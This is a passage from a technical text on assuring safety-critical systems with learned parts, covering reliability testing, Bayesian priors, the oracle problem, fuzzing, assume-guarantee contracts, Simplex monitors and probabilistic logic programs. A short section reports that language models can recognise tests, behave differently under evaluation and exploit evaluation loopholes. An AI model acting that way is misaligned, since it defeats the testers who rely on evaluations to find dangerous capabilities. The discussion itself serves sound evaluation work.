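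A third idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

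Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for t hours without a failure should expect only a 50% chance of another t hours without one. A developer's good record adds little confidence. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes. They thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but saw none for which this was yet possible.

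In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that judged the results were correct.

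### Using earlier evidence to reduce testing

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has enough evidence to supply all these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them when tests find few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses the full set of probabilities that is consistent with those beliefs and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

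*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show it is at least as safe.

Now suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple, verified backup system that can stop the car when the learned parts fail. In the most pessimistic case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, because a rate that is only slightly too high takes the most clean miles to rule out.

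The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If p is the human rate and ε is the target rate, n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^((p − ε)n). Testing has to raise them by a factor of 19/9, so

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, far more than the rule of three requires, while one who starts at 95% needs no test miles. Because the required mileage depends so heavily on the prior belief, the evidence for that belief deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test results. Zhao and colleagues also show that, with such a prior belief, no amount of testing can support a rate better than the target it specifies.

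A proof can enter the calculation as a probability that the software has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that fault-free software never fails, so a program with a 90% probability of being fault-free has at least a 90% chance of running for any period without failure. They then calculate the worst case for the remaining 10%. After a fleet of cars has used the program for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is more than 95%. If the initial probability is 50%, that chance is still above 80%.

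Rushby believes that careful checking could justify a probability of around one in 10,000 that a small verified program is imperfect. Little data supports such figures, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The approach also suits the median rule much better than the camera network, since no engineer would expect a network to judge every distance correctly.

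### How AI systems violate the conditions

The rule of three requires independent trials that resemble real use and run on the same system people will use. These conditions are hard to meet for any software, and harder for software that learns.

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If low sun causes the network to make an error on one image, it will probably cause an error on the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence is at best an approximation when a system makes successive decisions. A cautious tester might count each drive as one trial, which would greatly reduce the number of trials.

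Each kind of test case must also appear in testing about as often as it will in use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Small differences can matter for a learned system. Salako and Muhammad restrict each estimate to a narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second, and treat the next speed range as a different set. A chatbot's users are much harder to divide up this way, and they change what they ask once they learn what it can do.

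Developers can also tune a system to its tests, even without meaning to. Suppose they train 20 versions of a network, each with a failure rate of exactly 3/n, and give each its own n trials. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every trial, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developers report only that version, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Reusing the same test cases is worse, because the developers can keep changing the network until it passes them. The final test needs cases that had no influence on the design.

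Retraining the camera network creates a different system, so earlier test results for the camera are no longer valid, though a proof about the median rule still is. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable even an ordinary bug fix can make a program, so the tester needs a long run without failures after the fix. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a fixed safety system around the learned parts might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant, but they consider this only a first approximation because a retrained network may create different emergencies for the safety system to handle.

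Average scores can also hide inconsistency, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A score of 97% could mean that a model always fails the same 3% of questions, or that it fails every question 3% of the time. In the second case, it would get only about 74% of the questions right ten times in a row. Testers cannot distinguish the two cases by asking each question once, so they should ask each one several times.

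### When nobody knows the right answer

A tester must recognise failures to count them. Deciding whether a result is correct is called the oracle problem, and an oracle is whatever decides, such as a person, a formula or another program.

If an oracle detects only a fraction d of failures, n clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/(dn). With 3,000 clean trials, an oracle that misses half of all failures doubles this limit from one in 1,000 to one in 500. If the oracle can never detect a certain kind of failure, no number of trials will provide evidence about that kind.

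Salako and Muhammad show how difficult it can be to judge the decisions of a system that monitors a self-driving car and intervenes in emergencies. If the monitor does nothing and the car crashes, it clearly should have intervened. But if it brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, the tester has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which requires a model of the car and of how other drivers would have reacted.

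Incomplete records make this worse. Salako and Muhammad found that when a failure log doesn't distinguish needless braking from missed emergencies, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to interpret the log cautiously.

Donaldson ran into the oracle problem while testing compilers for graphics programs. The languages let graphics processors round numbers differently, so a program has no single correct image to compare with. He used metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give outputs that are related as expected, and so needs no known correct output. His tool GraphicsFuzz changed a program in ways that should not affect its result, for example by adding code that never runs. If the image then changed noticeably, the compiler had a bug.

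The same idea works for the camera network. A tester can mirror an image from left to right and check that the estimated distance stays about the same. But a network that outputs 50 metres for every image would pass this test, and it would also count as locally robust.

People often disagree about whether a language model's answer is right. Two doctors, for example, may judge the same medical advice differently. A company that uses a second language model to grade the answers also needs evidence about that model's errors.

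### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary program cannot behave better because it is being tested unless a programmer has written it to do so, but language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

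A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so testers can no longer assume that the trials resemble real use. Running more of the same trials would not help.

Discarding the trials in which a model mentions a test is a poor solution. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but mentions a test in 90% of them. Discarding those leaves 300 trials, which by the rule of three support a failure rate below 1%, compared with 0.1% for the full set. The remaining trials may also be unusual in other ways, and the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

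Testers can make their cases more realistic, or sample from real use after release, though failures at that stage may already do harm. They can also rely more on limits that hold regardless of how the model behaves, such as a verified program that controls which files the model can open.

### Searching for failures and sampling them

Sampling is an inefficient way to find rare faults, such as the violations in the corners of the two-input network's range. Fuzzing and adversarial attacks instead search for inputs that are likely to cause faults.

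Donaldson's career illustrates the appeal of testing. He spent years on GPUVerify, a tool that proves that programs for graphics processors are free of a common type of bug. It handled most of the programs he tried, but its running time was unpredictable and it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. When he gave talks about it, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler, which GPUVerify did not check. An undergraduate in his group, Christopher Lidbury, then built a tool that generated random programs and found more than 50 compiler bugs, with no false alarms.

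GraphicsFuzz later found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the group tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought Donaldson's company in 2018 and used the technique to add tests to the standard suite that Vulkan graphics drivers must pass.

None of this gives a failure rate. Donaldson notes that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends on how good the fuzzer is and how reliable the software already was, including how much it had already been fuzzed. Fuzzers also generate strange inputs far more often than users do. If a fuzzer finds 50 bugs, users might encounter all of them daily or never encounter any. If it finds none, the software may be excellent, or the fuzzer may have tested the wrong parts of it.

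Developers should search for failures while they can still fix them, then sample the finished system to estimate how often it fails. They should not count the fuzzer's millions of clean runs toward n in the rule of three, because those runs do not represent real use. A low failure rate in ordinary use provides little protection against an attacker, who also searches for weaknesses.

### Aiming tests at a proof's assumptions

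A proof tells testers where they can look for trouble. If the proof is correct, the system can violate its specification only when one of the assumptions is false. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating how often an assumption holds and supposing, to be safe, that the system fails whenever it does not. Let A mean that all the assumptions hold in a given emergency. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(A is false)

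Testing an assumption is often easier than testing the whole system. Nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions in traffic, but engineers can measure how quickly cars slow down on many roads. The results are also usually easier to judge. People may disagree about whether a car should have braked, but a surveyor can measure whether a distance estimate was more than half a metre too high.

A practical procedure is as follows:

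1. List the assumptions, including those about the code that connects the verified parts to everything else.
2. Rank them by how likely they are to be false and how much harm would follow. Rushby's experience suggests starting with errors in the formal statements, then gaps that the proof does not cover, and finally bugs in the proof tool.
3. Restate each assumption as something measurable, and decide in advance which results would violate it.
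4. Search for violations under the worst conditions that the proof is supposed to cover. After finding one, change the system or narrow the claim, and repeat the proof.
5. Once the search finds nothing more, sample fresh cases that resemble real use. To support a violation rate below one in 1,000, plan for 3,000 independent cases.
6. Test the complete system, because the list of assumptions may be incomplete. Rushby suggests generating these tests from the formal specification, which also supplies the expected results.
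7. After any change, repeat the tests for every assumption that the change could affect.

For the braking proof, steps 4 and 5 might look like this:

| Assumption | Where to search for violations | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking takes at least 8 metres per second off the speed every second | Polished or dusty roads, worn tyres, heavy loads, steep descents | Measured stops on randomly chosen dry roads |
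| The distance estimate is never more than half a metre too high | Motorcycles, trailers, low sun, deliberately altered images | Estimates compared with surveyed distances on randomly chosen drives |
| The brakes take hold within 0.2 seconds | Very cold weather, an overloaded computer | Delays measured in randomly chosen cars |
| The connecting code passes on distances in metres | Missing, extreme and badly formatted values | Recorded drives, replayed through the installed code and the formal model |

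The sample has to reflect emergencies, because the inequality is about how often the assumptions fail when the car needs to brake. Distance estimates from ordinary traffic could mislead if most emergencies happen at dusk. Engineers also need to know how often people drive the car on wet roads, where the proof does not apply.

Formal statements need tests as well. Donaldson's group wrote a mathematical model of the control-flow rules in SPIR-V, a language for graphics programs. They compared the model with the official text, the existing test suites, a checking tool and the opinions of the engineers who designed the rules. Each disagreement revealed an error in at least one of them, and the official specification now uses the group's simpler version of the rules.

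Proof tools come last in Rushby's ranking, but fuzzing them takes little effort. Randomly generated programs exposed 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice, and Rushby knew of no case where a flaw in a major verification system had led people to rely on a false result.

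## Combining results for the parts into a claim about the whole system

The engineers of the braking system now have proofs about the median rule and the controller, guarantees from two sensor makers, and test results for the camera and the brakes. The regulator wants a single claim about the whole car. These results do not automatically establish that claim, because each holds only under conditions that the other parts or the road must meet. Engineers track these conditions with contracts.

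### Contracts and refinement

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. The radar's contract might assume that the vehicle in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and guarantee a reading within half a metre of the true distance. The radar could then give any reading behind a motorcycle without breaking its contract, because a motorcycle is narrower than 1.8 metres.

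One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A radar that is accurate to 0.3 metres for vehicles at least 1.5 metres wide can therefore replace the original radar. A radar that is accurate to 0.1 metres but only for vehicles at least 2 metres wide cannot, even though it is more accurate, because the rest of the system may rely on the radar when following a narrower car.

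*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) explains how contracts help companies work together. A carmaker can build one part and order another from a supplier, with a contract for each. If the two contracts together refine the contract for the car, parts that meet their own contracts will together meet the car's. Engineers can also derive the contract for a missing part, using an operation called the quotient. Given the controller and the brakes, for example, they can use it to calculate how large an error in the distance the car can tolerate.

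Contracts are especially useful for learned parts, which developers replace often. After each replacement, engineers need new evidence only for that part's contract. They also need to prove only those properties of a network that the rest of the system relies on.

### Chaining contracts

The contracts for the braking system use the same numbers as the specification worked out earlier, where d is the true distance, e the estimated distance, v the speed and T(v) the danger threshold:

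| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and median rule | The radar and laser makers' conditions hold | e is at most 0.5 metres more than d |
| Brake controller | v is between 0 and 30 metres per second | Full braking whenever e is less than T(v) |
| Brakes | The road is dry | They take hold within 0.2 seconds, then reduce the speed by at least 8 metres per second every second |

Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. The threshold at that speed is 31.5 metres. When the estimated distance reaches the threshold, the first contract guarantees that the true distance is at least 31 metres. The second guarantees that the controller orders full braking. The third guarantees that the car travels at most 4 metres before the brakes take hold and at most 25 metres while it slows down. The car therefore stops with at least 2 metres to spare.

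If one part relies on an assumption that no other part guarantees, the contract for the whole car must also make that assumption. Here these assumptions include the dry road, the width of the vehicle in front and the weather.

*Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that can do some of this work by calculating the contract for a combination of parts. The constraints it supports are linear inequalities, according to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024). Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so engineers need another tool, such as a proof assistant, for the last step of the braking argument.

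### Adding up the evidence

Contracts for learned or physical parts rarely hold every time, so engineers attach probabilities to them. Suppose the car is safe whenever three contracts hold, and tests show with 99% confidence that each contract fails in at most 0.001 of emergencies. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances:

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃)

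Engineers use this bound twice. First, the share of emergencies in which any of the three contracts fails is at most 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003. Second, each set of tests had at most a 1% chance of giving too low a limit, so the chance that any of the three did is at most 3%. The car therefore fails in at most 0.003 of emergencies, with 97% confidence. Neither step assumes that the failures or the tests are independent.

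Vin and colleagues multiply the confidence levels instead, which does require independent tests. This would give 0.99³, or 97.03%, so assuming independence adds almost nothing here. It matters more with many contracts. With 100, the union bound gives a confidence of zero, while multiplying gives 37%. Neither would satisfy a regulator, so a system with many tested contracts needs much stronger evidence for each.

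Splitting a system into parts can increase the amount of testing needed. Engineers need about 4,600 failure-free trials to show with 99% confidence that a whole car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. To reach the same result through three contracts, with the allowance for error shared equally, they would need about 17,000 for each contract. Splitting helps when engineers can prove some of the contracts, test the parts more cheaply than the whole, or reuse earlier results.

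A proved contract adds no test error, but its assumptions may add to the failure rate. If the proof about the median rule assumes that the radar and laser are both accurate, and this is false in up to 0.002 of emergencies, engineers must include 0.002 in the sum. The figures must also all refer to the same kind of event. If each emergency lasts five seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, a camera that is wrong on one image in 1,000 could be wrong at least once in 5% of emergencies.

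### The braking and drone case studies

Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, combines proofs, simulations and assumptions in this way. In their braking study, the car had to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front, and its estimate of that distance had to be within 0.1 metres of the true value.

The median of the three sensors' readings is accurate whenever two of the sensors are, so the tool can count a scene as a success without simulating it if both makers' guarantees apply. In the study, both applied when the weather was clear and the car in front was at least 1.8 metres wide.

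The second study examined a drone that inspects a structure and must stay more than a metre from a wall and the floor. It makes one estimate of its position by satellite navigation, which is accurate when reception is good, and another from camera images and motion sensors, which is accurate when the wind is light. Vin and colleagues proved that the drone keeps its distance when reception is good, the wind is light and the motors respond as assumed, and they simulated the other cases.

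| | Braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation time for each analysis | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Share of scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Scenes counted without the proof | 3,594 | 1,752 |
| Scenes counted with the proof | 5,519 | 3,718 |
| Minimum success rate without the proof | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Minimum success rate with the proof | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the drone, the proof added 1,980 scenes to the 1,738 simulated ones, which halved the highest failure rate consistent with the results, from 0.39% to 0.19%. No simulated flight failed in either analysis, so the whole improvement comes from the added scenes.

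In the braking study, the simulations and the proof showed that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of scenes. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified at least 99% of the time. The failure rates are therefore at most 4.41% and 1%, or 5.41% combined, so the estimate is accurate and the brakes work as specified at least 94.59% of the time.

The paper describes the lower braking figure as the result of testing the system as a whole, but the assurance case the tool generated for that figure also contains the proof about the controller and the assumption about the brakes. The only difference is that the tool simulated the sensors in all conditions. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of the proof about the sensors, not of contracts in general.

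The braking figures are also inconsistent. Both analyses estimate how often the same sensors and median rule give an accurate distance in the same mix of scenes, so their failure rates should be similar. The distance was wrong in 220 of 3,594 scenes (6.1%) in the analysis without the proof, and in 197 of 5,519 (3.6%) in the analysis with it. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, and counting more scenes should make the estimate more precise without changing it much.

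One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors did not always meet the makers' guarantees. The two figures would agree if the distance was wrong in about 7.5% of the scenes the tool counted as proved. The proof would still be valid, but it would apply to better sensors than those in the simulator. Simulating a few hundred of the "proved" scenes would show whether this happened.

The formula for the median in the generated assurance case is also wrong. It takes the smaller of two numbers: the higher of readings 1 and 2, and the higher of readings 2 and 3. If sensor 2 reads far too high, the result is far too high, even when the other two sensors are right. The result is still accurate whenever sensors 1 and 2 are both accurate, so the mistake need not affect the proof for clear weather and wide cars. But in other conditions, it would remove much of the protection a median is supposed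 to give.

### Replacing a vision network with a table of its errors

Unlike the braking study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a real vision network, TaxiNet. The network is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses each camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then chooses whether to go straight, turn left or turn right.

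Păsăreanu and colleagues did not try to prove anything about the network's weights. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images, counted its mistakes, and replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. This is the part for the plane's heading:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
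| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centre line. Together with simple models of the controller and the plane, these tables show how the network's errors can accumulate and cause an accident. Suppose the plane starts on the centre line and heads straight. The controller has a 27% chance of turning right, usually because the network wrongly estimates that the plane is heading left. The plane is then to the right of the line and heading right. For the controller to turn right again, the network would normally have to make two errors at once, estimating that the plane is on the line and that it is heading left. A second right turn has about a 4% chance and would take the plane past the 35-degree limit on its heading, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 1%.

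The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences. It took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway within 30 steps. The network's size doesn't affect this calculation, because the table has the same number of entries however many weights the network has.

The study also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, based on patterns in its internal values. About 82% of the images passed, and the network got the heading right on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. The system takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. It would give up about once in 30 million attempts if rejections were independent, but a camera facing low sun could easily produce ten bad images in a row.

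The same problem affects the whole model, which draws a new, independent error at every step. The percentages are also estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals, but the software could not then analyze more than four steps within two hours. The intervals are also valid only if the images are representative and conditions do not change.

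In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the last assumption matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, and found that the network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the plane would stray too far within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the centre line and heading straight. This probability was 3% in bright conditions, 55% in dark conditions, and 32% if the light changed from bright to dark halfway. A single table for all the images gave 31%, which is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

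Watson and colleagues also found a way to cover changes in the light that nobody can predict. Suppose that, from any starting point in a certain set, each period of bright or dark conditions leads to an error with a probability of at most ε, and otherwise leaves the plane within the same set. The probability of an error over k periods, in any order, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This formula multiplies probabilities but does not require the periods to be independent, because the limit ε applies to every situation the plane could be in at the end of the previous period.

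### Monitors with a verified fallback

Engineers can also arrange a system so that its safety does not depend on the network. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the system and hands control to a simple, verified controller when the network's commands could become dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that designers deliberately sacrifice performance in this fallback controller to make it easier to analyse. In a car, for example, it might only brake.

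Call a situation recoverable if the fallback can keep the car safe from then on. Engineers need to prove two contracts:

- **Fallback**: from any recoverable situation, its command leads to another recoverable situation.
- **Monitor**: it lets the network's command through only if every situation that could follow is recoverable. Otherwise it uses the fallback's command.

If the car starts in a recoverable situation, it remains in one after every step, whichever controller acts. It therefore stays safe, and the proof requires no assumptions about the network's commands.

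The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback still has time to work. With ten checks a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor should therefore switch at 33.5 metres, not 31.5, and slightly earlier if the network could accelerate the car between checks. If it switches much too early, the car will brake unnecessarily and other drivers may run into it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

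Such monitors usually protect against a narrow set of dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on driving focuses on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A car could meet all these requirements and still never reach its destination.

The monitor also needs reliable information. If it gets the distance from the camera network, the same error can mislead both the controller and the monitor. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, addressed this problem in a taxiing system like the one above. They calculated the weakest assumption about the network's estimates under which the plane stays on the taxiway. This assumption excludes only sequences of estimates that could lead to an accident. They considered it infeasible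 to prove that the network always meets the assumption, and proposed checking it while the plane is moving.

An exact check would require the plane's true position, which the system may not have. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derived a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. The estimates determine the controller's commands, and a model of the plane shows where those commands could take it. A monitor can then raise an alarm without knowing the true position, but it could be wrong if the plane doesn't move as the model predicts, for example because of a gust of wind or a slippery taxiway.

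Some monitors use a neural certificate, a learned function meant to separate safe situations from dangerous ones. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) warns that such a monitor guarantees nothing unless the certificate is verified, and proposes verifying it while the system runs.

### Mistakes in combining results

The conclusion about a whole system can be wrong even when the result for each part is correct. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends analysing the whole system as well as its learned parts, because analysing a network on its own can miss dangers that arise from its interactions with other parts.

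A contract may depend on an assumption that no part of the system can guarantee. The radar's contract, for example, assumes a wide vehicle, but the next vehicle could be a motorcycle. If engineers drop this assumption when they combine the contracts, they will claim more than they have shown. They can instead keep it as a condition on the final claim, test the cases in which it is false, or add a monitor that detects those cases.

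**Circular assumptions.** Suppose the radar's software uses the camera's estimate to correct its own, and the camera's software does the reverse. Each has a contract that guarantees an accurate estimate if the other's is accurate. Both contracts hold even when both estimates are inaccurate, so together they don't prove that either estimate is accurate. The rules that Incer and colleagues give for combining contracts allow only the conclusion that the estimates are either both accurate or both inaccurate.

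Circular reasoning between two parts is sound if each part guarantees that its estimate will be accurate at the next time step whenever the other's has been accurate so far. If both estimates are accurate at the start, they then remain accurate. Engineers have to prove the starting condition separately.

A network's decisions can affect its later inputs. TaxiNet placed the plane correctly in 84% of images taken on the centre line but in only 25% of those taken far to the left, so one mistake can move the plane to a position where more mistakes are likely. A single accuracy figure does not capture this effect, especially if the test images came from planes that human pilots kept near the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate probabilities for each position.

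Their table still would not account for every kind of feedback. If engineers make the controller faster, for example, the images may become blurrier and the error rates for every position could change.

**Multiplying probabilities when failures have a common cause.** Suppose each of the car's three distance sensors fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies. The median of their readings can be wrong only if at least two sensors fail in the same emergency. If the failures were independent, this would happen in about three of every million emergencies.

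Now suppose that all the failures happen in heavy spray, which is present in 1% of emergencies and gives each sensor a 10% chance of failing. Each sensor still fails in one emergency in 1,000, so separate tests would give the same results as before. But at least two sensors fail in 2.8% of emergencies with heavy spray, or 280 in every million emergencies overall, which is more than 90 times as many as if the failures were independent.

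Engineers can calculate a limit that holds however the sensor failures are related. Together, the three sensors average 0.003 failures per emergency. A wrong median requires at least two failures, so it can happen in at most 0.003/2 = 0.0015 of emergencies. This limit is 500 times higher than the result of multiplying the probabilities.

Identical copies of a program share all its faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, describes this as the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear power plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that shared faults are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor can reduce them. A radar and a camera have less in common than two cameras, but heavy spray can still affect both. Before multiplying the sensors'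 failure rates, engineers would need to test them together in the conditions most likely to disable several at once.

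## Giving learned and rule-based components one logical meaning

Two components can share a contract only if its terms mean the same thing for both. A traffic rule may require a car to stop for a pedestrian, while the camera network produces the number 0.9 for an output labelled "pedestrian". Before engineers can use that number in a proof, they must decide what it means in the logic of the rule. One solution is a shared logical semantics, a single mathematical definition of what every component's statements mean. A well-developed version starts with logic programs and treats neural network outputs as uncertain facts in them.

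### Facts, rules and conclusions

A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules. This one describes a car at a junction:

1. pedestrian
2. stop if pedestrian
3. stop if red_light
4. hazard_lights if stop

Line 1 is a fact, and the other lines are rules. The program's meaning is the set of conclusions that follow from it. We find them by starting with the facts, adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already in the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. The first round adds "stop" and the second adds "hazard_lights". The result is the smallest set that contains the facts and satisfies the rules, and it doesn't depend on the order in which we apply them.

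Each conclusion comes with a proof. The hazard lights come on because the car stops (line 4), and the car stops because there is a pedestrian (lines 1 and 2). Nothing in the program leads to "red_light", so it counts as false, whereas in ordinary logic a statement that nobody can prove might still be true.

The calculation is fast for simple rules like these because a computer needs to apply each rule only once to each combination of objects the rule could refer to. With n cars, a rule about three cars takes at most n³ applications.

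### Exceptions and undefined statements

Suppose ambulances may drive through red lights in an emergency. Line 3 then becomes:

stop if red_light and not emergency

The condition "not emergency" holds when the program cannot derive an emergency. If the only fact is "red_light", the ambulance stops. If somebody adds the fact "emergency", the program can no longer prove that the ambulance must stop, so the ambulance may go. Laws and company policies are full of exceptions that work this way, but in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

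Rules that contain "not" can also go round in circles. Two drivers who reach a junction together might follow these rules:

- car_a_goes if not car_b_goes
- car_b_goes if not car_a_goes

The well-founded semantics, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf developed around 1990, deals with such rules by adding a third truth value, "undefined". For a program with these two rules, the ambulance rule and the fact "red_light", the calculation goes as follows:

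1. Find what is certain without relying on any "not". This gives only "red_light".
2. Find what is possible by accepting "not p" for every statement p that is not yet certain. This adds "stop", "car_a_goes" and "car_b_goes". "Emergency" is not even possible, so it is false.
3. Work out again what is certain, now accepting "not p" if p is false. This adds "stop".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any statement that is possible but not certain is undefined, which here means "car_a_goes" and "car_b_goes".

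The undefined result means that the rules do not determine which car goes first. Another approach, answer set programming, searches instead for complete and consistent solutions, and here it finds two, one for each car going first. Deciding whether a program has any such solution is NP-complete, whereas the four steps above take polynomial time.

ErgoAI, a logic-programming system that Grosof helped to develop, uses the well-founded semantics. Users can label rules and state which ones override others, which lets them add the exception for emergencies without rewriting the rule about red lights. Grosof explains that ErgoAI also uses "undefined" to mean "don't care", a technique called restraint. Some rules, such as "n + 1 is a number if n is a number", would otherwise keep a computer running forever. The user sets a limit, and ErgoAI treats statements beyond it as undefined.

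Engineers still have to decide what a car should do when "stop" itself is undefined. The cautious choice is to brake unless the program establishes that "stop" is false.

### Facts with probabilities

A camera rarely establishes a fact with certainty. ProbLog, a language from the Belgian university KU Leuven, therefore lets users attach a probability to each fact. In an example from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a network gives a probability of 0.9 that a picture contains a red light and 0.2 that it contains a pedestrian. If the two facts are independent, there are four possible situations, each of which is an ordinary logic program:

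| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Go |

The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of the situations in which it follows, so "stop" has a probability of 0.92. Adding the probabilities of its two proofs would give an impossible 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, because the situation in which both proofs hold would be counted twice.

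A program with n uncertain facts has 2ⁿ possible situations, and nobody knows a method that adds up their probabilities quickly for every program. ProbLog rewrites the sum as a network of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts. This often makes the calculation much shorter, but it does not help in the worst case.

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog by taking the probabilities from a neural network. Its standard example is to add two handwritten digits. The network reads each image, and a single rule defines the sum. Suppose it reads the first image as 3 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1, and the second as 4 with probability 0.8 or 2 with probability 0.2. Two combinations add up to 7:

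P(3 and 4) + P(5 and 2) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The other possible sums are 5, with probability 0.18, and 9, with probability 0.08.

The same formula can train the network. If the correct sum is 7, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of that sum from 0.74 towards 1. A small increase in the probability that the first digit is 3 raises the probability of the sum by 0.8 times that increase, compared with only 0.2 times for the same increase for 5, so training favours 3. Over many examples, a network can learn to read individual digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sums.

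### Valid inferences from wrong probabilities

The figure of 0.74 is only as good as the network's probabilities. Suppose that when the network reads an image as 3 with probability 0.9, the digit really is 3 only 70% of the time and 5 the other 30%. The true probability of 7 is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

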